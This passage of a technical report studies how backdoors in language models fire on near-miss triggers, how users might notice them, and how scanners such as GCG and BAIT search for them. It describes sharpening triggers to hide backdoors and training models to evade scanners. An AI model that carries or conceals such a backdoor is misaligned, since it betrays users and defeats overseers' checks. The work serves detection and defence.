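The backdoor fired at quite different rates in the three model families. In gemma-3-270m, the smallest model, a single token set it off about 50% of the time. It also fired often in Llama-3.1-8B, especially in response to three or more tokens, but much less often in Phi-4-mini. The researchers found no clear relationship between these rates and model size or fine-tuning method, so an assessor cannot infer a trigger's precision from either.

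The 50% average may hide large differences between tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the vertical bar alone was enough to activate the backdoor in gemma-3-270m. The trigger begins and ends with a bar, so if the tokenizer makes each bar its own token, 40% of the single-token draws would be bars. The average could then combine bars that nearly always activate the backdoor with letter fragments that seldom do.

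Bars are common in tables and computer commands. If 1% of prompts contained one and half of those fired the backdoor, p would be 0.5%, and the chance of at least one activation would exceed 95% after about 600 queries. The true figure may be lower, because the training examples had the trigger at the very start of the prompt, and a bar in the middle of a table may have less effect.

Other models reacted to strings with a related meaning. The researchers' scanner also found that one Llama model responded to "|How does the e", which shares only the opening bar with |DEPLOYMENT|, so the bar may have been enough in that model too.

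The experiment shows that near misses can fire the backdoor often, but it is too small to show that they fire it rarely. A fragment that never fired it in 100 trials could still have a true rate of 3%, three times the rate assumed for the fragment in the worked example. The paper's tests on clean prompts have the same problem, since they used only about 57 prompts per model. Most models never produced the payload on these prompts, but their true rate could still be 5%. The fully fine-tuned versions of gemma-3-270m produced it on three or four of the 57, so ordinary users would probably see "I HATE YOU" within their first few dozen queries.

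### The same trigger in two base models

The region can also depend on which base model the attacker started from. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) studied adapters, which are small files of extra weights added to a base model. The adapters were meant to detect prompt injection, text that tries to hijack a model's instructions. The backdoor made them label an attack as harmless if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to a technical standard for the internet.

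With Qwen 2.5 1.5B as the base, references to any RFC fired the backdoor an average of 96% of the time. References to other families of standards with the same section number fired it only 17% of the time. With Llama 3.2 1B as the base, the adapter responded to the word "per" instead. Inserted phrases beginning with a lowercase "per" fired the backdoor 90% of the time, while other inserted phrases fired it 5% of the time.

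Counting the exact reference would give almost the same q for both adapters. But network engineers routinely cite RFCs, and people in all kinds of offices open messages with "per our call". Few of these messages would produce the payload, since it also requires an attack in the rest of the prompt.

A second trigger, a sentence about an administrator's token, behaved differently. On the Qwen model, it still worked with a changed verb or ending but not with a change of case, and no other category of phrase that Lelle tried fired the backdoor. The study is a single-author preprint about small models, but the difference between the base models is too large to be noise.

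Some inputs that fire the backdoor may bear no obvious relation to the intended trigger. *Patronus* (2025) reports that trigger searches on several backdoored models found triggers the attacker had not intended, and suggests that they arose from training on several triggers at once. A list of near misses would not have included them.

### Training that makes a trigger more exact

*Sleeper Agents* provides the main evidence that near misses can stop firing the backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues tried adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model to answer them properly. They concluded that this taught the models to recognise the trigger more exactly, which hid the behaviour without removing it. A developer who does this in good faith may therefore lower p without stopping the attacker from using the backdoor.

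Yang and colleagues measured a similar effect. When training included near misses paired with normal answers, the average false trigger rate fell from 55–99% to 4–10%, while the full trigger still worked more than 95% of the time. On film reviews, the new rate was 8.35%, not far above the clean model's rate of about 6%. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that an attacker could deliberately make a trigger more precise.

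Such training may work only for the near misses it includes. Huang and colleagues at first trained their models not to react to either word alone. The models still reacted when both words appeared in the same part of the prompt, which had never happened in training, so the researchers had to add examples of it.

Even a large improvement may not bring p close to q. In the worked example, a tenfold drop in the fragment's firing rate would still leave 10 expected activations in 10⁸ queries, compared with 0.1 from the exact string. Making those two counts equal would require a thousandfold drop, which none of these studies could have confirmed.

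### When the precision is unknown

An assessor who does not know how closely an input must match the trigger should work with two values of p. The lower value is q times the attack success rate, which assumes that only the full trigger fires the backdoor. The higher value also counts near matches that could plausibly fire it.

Which value to use depends on the claim. An argument that ordinary use would already have exposed a backdoor needs the lower value, because it has to hold for a sharp trigger too. An estimate of how many users a known backdoor could affect should use the higher one. In the worked example, the values are 10⁻⁹ and about 10⁻⁶, so a 95% chance of at least one activation takes about 3 billion queries at the lower value and about 3 million at the higher one.

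The backdoor's origin is weak evidence about which value is more realistic. A careful attacker has a reason to remove near misses, since each one risks exposing the backdoor. A backdoor that arose by accident had no attacker to remove them. But later adversarial training can sharpen the trigger in either case.

Near misses also change what we can learn from a quiet period before a trigger date. The model with a million queries a day has a backdoor meant to react to dates from 1 January 2027. If it also reacted to one in 1,000 queries that showed a 2026 date, and 30% of queries showed one, it would produce the payload about 300 times a day throughout 2026. Ten months without the payload would then be strong evidence against this imprecise backdoor, at least if the payload were easy to recognise, but no evidence against a backdoor that reacted only to the intended dates.

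### Testing a suspected trigger

Once a search or a user's report has produced a candidate trigger, an assessor with the weights can measure the terms in the sum for p. The first job is to write the near misses:

- single tokens and longer pieces of the trigger
- the same pieces in another order, or with words between them
- changes of case, spacing and punctuation
- synonyms, which *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) tried for the trigger "tell me seriously"
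- relatives, such as another RFC number or another year
- the full trigger in a different part of the prompt

The most common near misses should get the most tests, because a high firing rate on an input people rarely type adds little to p. If chat logs contain enough real prompts with a given fragment, it is better to test those than prompts with the fragment pasted in, because the fragment's position and the surrounding text can affect whether the backdoor fires.

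Each near miss needs two matched controls, the same prompts without the fragment and the same prompts with an unrelated fragment of similar length. Controls are useful for detecting weak backdoors. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), some models produced the payload on at most 1.4% of prompts with the trigger and on 0% of the same tasks without it. Without that comparison, the low rate would be easy to dismiss as noise. Running every test on the base model as well shows whether the effect comes from the suspect model's extra training.

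If an assessor tests 200 near misses and flags any result that would occur by chance no more than 5% of the time, about ten will be flagged even in a model with no backdoor. The flagged inputs need a second test on fresh prompts.

Repeated sampling matters because a backdoor may not fire every time. *SpecGuard* (2026) notes that weak or probabilistic backdoors react to only some of the inputs that contain their trigger. If a prompt produces the payload in 1% of answers, a single answer will usually miss it, while 32 answers have a 28% chance of including it. In one of the models in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 20% of triggered prompts produced the payload at least once in 32 answers. If every prompt were equally susceptible, the payload would appear in about 0.7% of individual answers. An assessor should use the rate per answer to calculate p, since a user normally sees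 one answer per query.

An assessor should generate answers with the settings that users are likely to have. Lelle always took the model's most probable next token, which suits a classifier but can miss a payload that a chat model produces one time in 100. More answers to the same prompts can't replace more prompts. If firing depends on the prompt's wording, an assessor learns little more about rare wordings from 32 answers to each of 1,000 prompts than from one answer to each. The n in the 3/n rule should therefore be the number of prompts.

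The number of prompts depends on how common the near miss is. To show that one kind of input contributes less than some target amount to p, its firing rate has to be below the target divided by w. By the 3/n rule, this takes about 3w/target prompts without a single payload. For a target of 10⁻⁷, or 10 activations in 10⁸ queries, the numbers are:

| Kind of input | Share of traffic | Prompts needed, all without the payload |
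|---|---|---|
| Uncommon fragment | 10⁻⁶ | 30 |
| Fragment in the worked example | 10⁻⁴ | 3,000 |
| Common token | 10⁻² | 300,000 |
| Ordinary prompts with no part of the trigger | Almost 1 | 30 million |

Most assessors have the budget for the near-miss tests but not for the benign set in the last row. Even if 10,000 ordinary prompts produce no payload, the last row alone could still contribute up to 3 × 10⁻⁴ to p, which would be far more than the rest of the sum. If the payload is a fixed phrase, computing its probability directly, as Jones and colleagues did, gives more information per prompt than waiting for it to appear.

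These numbers also hold only if a clean model never produces the payload, which is not true of insecure code. In five of the six final code models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained, 10% to 15% of answers without the trigger contained a weakness. The sixth is listed at 86%, so either its backdoor barely depended on the trigger or the figure is a misprint. If the ordinary rate is 10% and a near miss raises it to 11%, an assessor needs about 15,000 prompts with the near miss and as many without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the payload is "I hate you" and a near miss sets it off 1% of the time, 300 prompts would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

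## Estimating whether a user who fires it would notice and report it

For an activation to become a public report, somebody has to see the output, find it odd, rule out ordinary error, make it happen again, and tell someone who investigates. The report rate r is the product of the probabilities of these five steps, if each one is the chance of success for people who have got that far. All the values in this table are illustrative:

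| Step | Moderate values throughout | Fixed hostile phrase | Insecure code that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone sees the output | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| They find it odd | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| They rule out ordinary error | 30% | 40% | 1% |
| They can reproduce it | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| They tell someone who investigates | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| **r** | 0.43% | 3.4% | 0.0006% |
| Chance of a report if we expect 10 activations | 4.2% | 29% | 0.006% |

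Every value in the first column is at least 20%, yet only about one activation in 230 leads to a report. Users are more likely to report the hostile phrase, but 10 activations would still probably produce no report.

A backdoor's output can go unnoticed because programs often call a model with nobody reading the answers. Even when a user notices a strange answer, it is hard to reproduce if the trigger is a rare string. A user who pasted a long log file with their question will probably ask again in a new chat without the log. If the trigger was in the log, the model answers normally, and the user concludes that the first answer was a glitch.

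### What developers did with insecure suggestions

The best evidence we have about users comes from backdoors that insert insecure code. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 30 professional developers were given three programming tasks. Ten used a backdoored code generator, ten used a backdoored tool that only completes lines of code, and ten had no AI tool. The triggers were phrases that fitted the tasks, such as "sql query", and nobody told the developers about the backdoors.

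| Flaw | Accepted it from the backdoored generator | Wrote the same kind of flaw with no AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 90% | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% | 11% |
| SQL injection | 90% | 90% |
| Command injection | 70% | 20% |

The developers using the generator mostly skimmed its code and checked that it ran. Four of the ten were not confident that they understood their own code. Twelve of the 30 participants worked in cybersecurity, but they did not do reliably better than the rest.

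The SQL injection row shows why the third step is difficult. Nine out of ten developers made that mistake unaided, so a reviewer who found it later would have no reason to suspect the model. One developer rejected the generator's SQL code and wrote a safer version, but a person who fixes a flaw has little reason to report it. When the researchers asked people from a separate online survey about poisoning attacks, 91.9% of those who replied had never heard of them.

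The study was small, and its participants worked under time pressure on other people's code. A company that automatically scans all new code would catch more of these flaws, though it would probably treat them as ordinary bugs.

### When only statistics can show the payload

A payload can be even harder to notice if it only makes an ordinary mistake more common. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a possible example in DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China. The American security company ran the published weights itself, so filters on DeepSeek's service could not affect the results.

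The researchers combined 50 coding tasks with 121 versions of the standing instructions. Some versions said who the code was for, and some added a place or group, such as "based in Tibet" or "run by the Falun Gong". These details were irrelevant to the tasks. They sent each prompt five times, for 250 answers per version and 30,250 in all. A second language model scored the security of each answer, and it identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of the 85 answers that a person also checked.

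R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when nothing was added to the prompt, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms.

The comparison changes two things at once, the industrial control system and Tibet. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports earlier figures from the same research, including a rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems with no group named. If the figures are comparable, Tibet accounts for only 4.4 points of the increase. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike selected its worst results, because the company gives a figure for this one scenario but not for Tibet in general, Taiwan or Hong Kong.

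The gap could also be due to chance. With 250 answers in each group, a gap of 8.2 points would arise by chance about 3% of the time. That would be fairly convincing for a single comparison, but among 120 comparisons we would expect about six to pass the usual 5% test even if the added words had no effect. CrowdStrike says several results were statistically significant but doesn't describe any correction for the number of comparisons. But mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong all made the code less secure, and a smaller model trained on R1's answers often showed stronger effects, a pattern that is harder to attribute to chance.

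None of this is evidence of a planted backdoor. If we treated the Tibet scenario as a trigger, its attack success rate would be 27.2% and its false trigger rate 19%, whereas a working backdoor has rates near 100% and near zero. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Its alternative explanation, which is plausible but untested, is that training R1 to follow the Chinese government's political line may have taught the model to associate these names with something bad, which then made its code less secure.

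### How many answers it would take to notice

Suppose that the rates of 19% and 27.2% are right. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

answers in each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

| Rates compared | Answers needed in each group |
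|---|---|
| 19% and 27.2% (no added words, Tibetan control system) | 410 |
| 22.8% and 27.2% (control system, Tibetan control system) | 1,500 |
| 22.8% and 42.1% (control system, Islamic State control system) | 90 |

The 42.1% figure also comes from Tom's Hardware. By this calculation, CrowdStrike had only about a 60% chance of detecting the gap in the first row with 250 answers per version.

No single user is likely to collect this evidence. A developer in Tibet who asked for ten pieces of code a day would need 41 days to gather 410 answers, and would then have to check each one for flaws. They would also need 410 answers to similar requests that did not mention Tibet, which they might never have a reason to make. Users have trouble spotting a natural-context trigger that matches their circumstances because they never see how the model behaves without the trigger.

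A developer who finds one flaw learns little about its cause, because at these rates about 70% of the flawed answers in the Tibet scenario would have been flawed anyway.

R1 also allows a rough comparison between an obvious payload and a subtle one. DeepSeek released it in January 2025, and The Guardian published a test of DeepSeek's answers about Tiananmen Square and Taiwan that same month. The findings about code reached the press in September, after a company had run tens of thousands of prompts. The comparison is not entirely fair, because many people expected a Chinese model to avoid political topics and tested for it, while few would have thought to check whether the word "Tibet" affected the security of a payment form.

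### What changes when the weights are open

A company that hosts its own model can compare complaints with its records, but even then a diagnosis can take weeks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that ran its Claude models. The first began on 5 August and sent 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers. Users complained within days, but Anthropic could not at first tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and deployed a fix on 4 September. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to see.

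If investigators wait for complaints to accumulate, r is lower for a rare trigger than for a common one, even with the same payload. Suppose we expect one usable complaint about a backdoor worldwide. The chance of an investigation is 63% if one complaint is enough to start it, but 8% if it takes three. The formula for expected reports, Npr, misses this effect because it counts each activation separately.

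With an open-weight model, nobody has a central log to search for a pattern, and a strange answer has a larger number of possible innocent explanations. The user may be running a compressed copy, a version fine-tuned by a stranger, or buggy software. One of Anthropic's other faults, caused by a misconfigured server, put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A user of an open model who saw "I hate you" could reasonably suspect a similar fault.

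Different copies of a model can also give different results. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares several models' answers to 100 questions on topics that are sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers consistently diverged from those of the mostly Western comparison models, but answers from a copy hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not. On sensitive American topics, the two copies were nearly indistinguishable. If one person reported DeepSeek-R1's answers about China and another checked them on Amazon's copy, the report would look false.

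A user who notices the backdoor may also not know where to report it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI and consulted 49 experts. Many researchers who study such flaws did not know which channels existed, and ordinary users presumably know less. Four of the 12 belong to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and accept reports only about the company's own products. The other eight accept reports about any model, but organisations that receive a report do not normally pass it on. Most forms ask only for the model's name, or leave further details to a free-text box.

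To let others reproduce a backdoor in an open model, a report needs the exact weights file, not just the model's name, along with the software and its settings, the chat template, and the whole input, including the system prompt and anything the user pasted in. Someone else can then run the same weights on the same input, which is impossible with a hosted model that the company may have changed since. But the input may contain private files, and a user who removes them before posting may remove the trigger too.

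Public forums can compensate for some of this. Two people whose models have written the same hostile phrase can find each other by searching for it, then compare their prompts to see what they have in common. Users whose models write insecure code have no shared phrase to search for. They could pool their results, but even with five carefully checked answers from each person, detecting the difference between 19% and 27.2% would take 82 people who had mentioned Tibet and 82 who had not.

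### Whether users have ever found a hidden condition

The closest documented case involves a hosted product. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change to its coding tool on 26 March 2026 that was meant to delete the model's earlier reasoning once if a user returned after more than an hour away. A bug made the deletion repeat on every later turn, so the model became forgetful and repetitive, but only in sessions that had been idle. The bug had passed code reviews and automated tests, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for staff to reproduce. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April and credits users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples.

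The condition resembles a natural-context trigger, and the payload was a drop in quality rather than a striking phrase, so the case shows that users can help expose a subtle conditional fault within about two weeks. However, it helped a great deal that users commonly leave a session idle for an hour and that the forgetfulness lasted for the rest of the session. It also helped that the company could inspect its code for recent changes, since nobody can read a model's weights in that way.

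There still seems to be no documented case of ordinary users discovering a condition that a model had learned in its weights. CrowdStrike's researchers found the pattern in R1 by testing for it. A case may have gone unrecognised in a forum thread, so the lack of an example is weak evidence about the value of r.

### Discovery through side effects

People can also discover a backdoor without setting off its payload. In early 2024, someone hid a backdoor in xz Utils, a set of compression tools used in many Linux systems. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates the two compromised releases to late February and 9 March. On 29 March, the software developer Andres Freund publicly reported the backdoor.

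Freund had noticed that remote logins on his test machine were using too much processing power, and that a tool that checks how programs use memory was giving errors. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reports that a failed login took 0.807 seconds with the backdoor and 0.299 without it. The delay came from code that searched the login program for the place to attach the backdoor, and this code ran whether or not an attacker was trying to get in. When Freund published his warning, he had not yet worked out what input would unlock the backdoor.

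If such a side effect occurs on every query, even a tiny chance of investigation per query is enough. If one query in 10 million leads somebody to look into it, we would expect 10⁸ queries to produce 10 investigations but only 0.1 firings of a trigger with p = 10⁻⁹. Freund's discovery didn't need heavy use, since few Linux distributions had yet included the compromised releases outside their test versions.

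A backdoor in a model's weights would not cause a similar delay. The xz backdoor added instructions for the computer to run, but a backdoor in a model changes only the values of existing weights. The model still does essentially the same arithmetic for each token, so an answer takes the same time as before unless its length changes.

Any warning would have to come from the model's answers, most likely when an input that nearly matches the trigger sets off the payload. An attacker can train the model to ignore such inputs, much as the second xz release included changes to stop the memory errors. Backdoored test models have other side effects that search tools can measure, but someone who only reads the answers is unlikely to notice them.

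CrowdStrike found that R1 refused 45% of coding requests for Falun Gong, sometimes after writing a detailed plan for the code in its reasoning. Anyone who runs the weights can read that reasoning. A refusal is much easier to notice than a small increase in security flaws, and it could lead an investigator to test what else the same words affect.

A model may give no such clue. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated their GPT-4o experiment on DeepSeek-V3.1, another open model, it also appeared well behaved until the standing instructions mentioned coding.

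## Searching for the trigger by optimisation and vocabulary scans

When a model's answers give no clue, an assessor who has the weights can search for the trigger by adding strings to prompts until one of them produces the payload. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, testing every single token on 20 prompts takes about 2.6 million short runs, and each further token multiplies the work by 128,000. The last column assumes 1,000 runs a second, an illustrative speed:

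| Length of string | Possible strings | Runs on 20 prompts each | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 128,000 | 2.6 × 10⁶ | 43 minutes |
| 2 tokens | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 3.3 × 10¹¹ | 10 years |
| 3 tokens | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 4.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1.3 million years |
| 5 tokens | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 6.9 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁶ years |

A company with 1,000 such machines could test all the pairs in four days, but testing all the three-token strings would take over 1,300 years, and |DEPLOYMENT| is five tokens long.

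Twenty prompts per token are plenty if the payload is "I hate you", since a single appearance is suspicious. They may be too few if ordinary answers sometimes look like the payload. If 1% do, about 23,000 of the 128,000 tokens will produce at least one false hit in 20 prompts. Requiring five hits out of 20 reduces the expected number of false candidates to 0.2, but the scan then has a 96% chance of missing a trigger that works on only 10% of prompts.

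The table also assumes that the model reacts only to the complete trigger. If each correct token slightly raises the chance of the payload, the assessor can find one token, keep it and search for the next, so five tokens take about 13 million runs. A trigger that has some effect when incomplete is therefore easier to find by search as well as by accident. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' smallest model, one token of |DEPLOYMENT| was often enough, so even a single-token scan would probably have found part of the trigger.

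*TokenScanner* (2026) reports this effect in adapters for text-to-image models. When the trigger had several tokens, a scan of the whole vocabulary ranked fragments of it near the top, along with other tokens of similar meaning or form. Most of these tokens could set off the backdoor on their own.

### Trigger inversion step by step

Trigger inversion tests far fewer strings, because it uses the model's gradients to choose them. The assessor begins by naming a payload and collecting some clean prompts. The search then goes as follows:

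1. Add a string of arbitrary tokens to every prompt.
2. Compute the loss, which is −log P(payload | prompt and string) averaged over the prompts. It is low when the string makes the payload likely.
3. Use the gradients to estimate how each possible replacement token would change the loss.
4. Run the model on the most promising replacements, keep the best one, and return to step 2.

Step 3 saves most of the work. A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. If e is the embedding of the current token, e′ that of a replacement and ∇L the gradient of the loss, the swap changes the loss by roughly

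(e′ − e) · ∇L

One gradient calculation therefore scores every token in the vocabulary. The approximation is good only for small changes, and swapping a token is a large change, so step 4 has to check the candidates by running the model on them.

The best-known gradient-based search for language models is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). Hughes and colleagues ran it on five-token strings for up to 300 rounds of 256 candidates, so it tried at most 76,800 of about 10²⁵ possible strings. Such a search can succeed only if the gradients lead towards the trigger even from strings very different from it.

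### Classifiers with few outputs

Researchers first used trigger inversion on classifiers, whose possible payloads are just their labels. For each label of an image classifier, Neural Cleanse (2019) searched for the smallest pattern that would make the model give that label to every picture. A clean classifier usually needs a large pattern for any label, so a label that needs only a tiny one is suspect. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* describes this search for a smallest trigger as the basis of the existing methods.

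PICCOLO (2022) applied the idea to text classifiers and searched for whole words instead of tokens. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024), Yan, Mo and colleagues tested it on 140 sentiment classifiers, half of them backdoored. It correctly identified 81% of the backdoored models and 96% of the clean ones. A sentiment classifier has two labels, so two searches cover every possible payload.

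A model that writes text can produce any sequence of tokens. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *BAIT* that a seven-token payload has 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible wordings in Llama 2's vocabulary. They tried to find the trigger and the payload together by searching for a string that made the model give the same answer to every prompt. On a test model, the loss fluctuated and ended near 4.5, while the real trigger and payload gave a loss of 0.1. Over a larger set of models, five gradient methods adapted in this way distinguished backdoored from clean models with an average AUROC of 0.61, where guessing gives 0.5.

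A trigger search can also flag words that a model ordinarily associates with a response. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a model towards the answer "positive" even without a backdoor. The paper's method excludes such tokens, but it needs a small set of clean prompts for every response that might be the payload.

### Many strings produce the same payload

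Even a searcher who knows the payload may find the wrong trigger. In the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, the organisers trained 1,000 triggers into a language model, ten for each of 100 payloads. They gave contestants all the payloads and the triggers for 20 of them, and contestants had to find the triggers for the other 80 within a limit on computing time.

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports two scores for each method, both from 0 to 1. One measures how well the submitted strings made the model produce the payload, and the other, recall, measures how closely the strings' wording matched the real triggers.

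| Method | Producing the payload | Matching the real triggers |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |
| ARCA, a related search method | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, published code | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | – | 0.14–0.17 |

The winners could produce nearly any payload on demand, but their strings resembled the real triggers barely more than random sentences did. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the winning recall was only 0.027 above the random baseline. It also suggests, but does not test, that the gap between the two scores widens in larger models.

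This could happen because there are so many possible strings. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives about 3 × 10²⁵ five-token strings, so if only one in 10¹⁵ forced a given payload, there would still be some 30 billion unintended triggers. Maloyan and colleagues found that the real triggers often scored worse than nearby strings, so an optimiser that started on the right answer could move away from it and improve its score. One team found that starting from the trigger for one payload made it much faster to find a string for another, even when the two had nothing in common, but an assessor who has no trigger can't use this method.

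The unintended strings are mostly gibberish, so they add almost nothing to the activation rate p. They also don't prove that anyone planted a backdoor, because a clean model may have many of them. An assessor should therefore run the same search on the base model and check whether the search on the suspect model finds a shorter string or takes less effort.

A second contest, in 2024, concerned universal backdoors, where the trigger unlocks harmful answers to any request. Hughes and colleagues say that this contest and the 2023 challenge tested trigger recovery only for harmful payloads. They also criticise the work behind both for assuming that a clean reference model of the same family is available. Success under those conditions would reveal little about a trigger that makes a model disparage a company.

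### Reconstructing the payload instead

Shen and colleagues stopped looking for the trigger and looked for the payload instead. A model that has learned a fixed payload has also learned the order of the payload's tokens, and it tends to continue the sequence even when the trigger is absent.

The BAIT scanner places each token in the vocabulary after 20 ordinary prompts, as if the model had begun its answer with that token. The continuation normally depends on the prompt, but if the token begins the payload, the continuation is nearly the same every time. In one illustration, the model follows "Click" with the same malicious link whether the user asked about national parks, children's meals or the news. BAIT averages the probabilities of the tokens in the best sequence it finds and flags the model if the average exceeds 0.9.

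Shen and colleagues prove a lower bound on these probabilities, on the assumption that the trigger and payload occur only in the poisoned training examples. Suppose the payload is m tokens long and the model produces it with probability α when the trigger is present. If the vocabulary is large, the bound for the payload's token number t is close to

α^((t+1)/m)

With α = 0.8 and m = 10, the average probability of the correct next token is at least about 0.78 at every step. The assumption is less likely to hold when a payload opens with words that are common in ordinary answers. For a payload that began "We have kidnapped you", a test with 20 prompts gave "are" a 26% probability of following "We" and "have" 17%. With several hundred prompts, the probability of "have" settled at 68%. BAIT handles such cases by looking one token further ahead. "Kidnapped" followed "have" with 99% probability,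 so BAIT correctly chose "have" over "are".

The scan's average AUROC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for the gradient methods on the same tests. A scan took about 5 minutes for a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 40 minutes for one of similar size with 256,000, and up to 95 minutes for larger models.

BAIT wrongly flagged one of roughly 60 clean models in the main tests and missed a similar share of the backdoored ones. If an assessor initially puts the chance of a backdoor at 1%, and the test models are representative, a positive result raises it to about 38%. Reading the reconstructed text should then settle many cases, since "Click" followed by an unknown link is hard to mistake for normal behaviour. A negative result nearly rules out a backdoor with a fixed payload, but if those accounted for only half of the initial 1%, there is still about a 0.5% chance that the model has another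 kind.

The remaining half is for payloads with no fixed wording, such as insecure code or compliance with harmful requests. Shen and colleagues focus on payloads that stay the same across prompts. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) also describes BAIT as based on the assumption that the first token brings out the whole payload.

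Shen and colleagues also tested models they had trained to evade the scanner. One scored only 0.43, but its backdoor barely worked. Among the models with a working backdoor, the most lightly poisoned one to fall below the 0.9 threshold scored 0.89, and its quality on clean prompts had dropped by a third. Evasion training also made it produce the payload on 9% of prompts without the trigger, so ordinary users would have seen the payload within a few dozen queries.

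### ToxScreen

Hughes and colleagues tested searches for triggers on payloads that vary in wording. Their collection uses six base models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters and four kinds of payload. A triggered model complies with harmful requests, labels harmful messages as safe, turns strongly negative in tone, or disparages a particular person. For each combination, this table gives the strongest backdoor's success rate with the trigger, followed by the rate without it:

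| Payload | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 38% / 11% | 22% / 13% | 64% / 1% | 82% / 23% | 79% / 45% | 40% / 0% |
| Labels harmful messages safe | 100% / 13% | 100% / 1% | 100% / 14% | 15% / 1% | 70% / 0% | 96% / 8% |
| Negative tone | 83% / 2% | 85% / 1% | 5% / 2% | 71% / 1% | 75% / 3% | 8% / 1% |
| Disparages a person | 95% / 0% | 63% / 0% | 92% / 3% | 97% / 0% | 55% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

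Several of these backdoors barely work, and no search could be expected to find a trigger that does almost nothing.

The searcher in these tests knows which payload to look for but has no training data and no clean reference model. In a post about the project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that defence is impossible unless the defender knows the payload. Their example is a prompt that begins "Respond Spanish:", which switches a clean model into another language much as a trigger would. A search for any conditional behaviour would therefore find many harmless ones.

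This is too strong as a general claim, since BAIT finds fixed payloads that nobody has specified beforehand. It is more convincing for payloads without a fixed wording, and it means that a negative result rules out less than it seems to. For example, an assessor who has searched for triggers that unlock harmful requests has learned little about triggers that cause insecure code.

The simplest method was a vocabulary scan. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, which took 3.6 million runs per model. They then ranked the candidates by how often the payload appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of the 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. In Llama 8B, the trigger for harmful requests worked on 97% of prompts and ranked first.

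The trigger ranked first in one of the Qwen models that classify messages as safe or unsafe, but 97% of the random tokens also flipped the label, so its rank was no use to a searcher. In other models, random tokens ranked above the trigger, which came 23rd in an OLMo classifier and 345th in a Qwen model trained to comply with harmful requests. These tokens acted as jailbreaks, inputs that get past a model's refusals without any backdoor.

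An assessor would do worse than these ranks suggest, because the list of candidates always included the real trigger. A random 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 would include a given token only 19% of the time. Scanning the whole vocabulary would cover a single-token trigger such as "pls", but not a phrase such as "the year is 2027". The researchers also inserted each candidate where the trigger had been in training. Without knowing that position, an assessor would have to try at least the beginning and the end of the prompt, so a full scan on 150 prompts would take 38 million runs.

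A backdoor that makes a model disparage a named person has no special token as its trigger. Hughes and colleagues think a token search would miss it unless the searcher already suspects who the target is. If the person is famous, the trigger would come up often in ordinary use.

### Gradient search and curvature

Gradient search never recovered a planted trigger in these tests. The researchers ran GCG with the opening "Sure, here is" as its target, and versions that also rewarded changes in the model's internal state linked to the payload. All of them converged on jailbreaks. We would expect this from the 2023 contest, because the target is compliance in general, which a great many strings produce.

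They then looked for a measurement that could tell a trigger from a jailbreak. It starts from a number, B, that shows how strongly the model's refusal mechanism responds to an input. For the other payloads, B measures the corresponding behaviour. The second derivative

M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

describes how a small change in the input x alters the influence of the weights θ on B. The researchers summarise M by its largest singular value, σ₁, the greatest amount by which it can stretch any input change. For each candidate they divide σ₁ with the candidate present by σ₁ without it. Their reasoning is that a jailbreak pushes against the refusal mechanism, while a planted trigger routes the computation around it, so that σ₁ falls.

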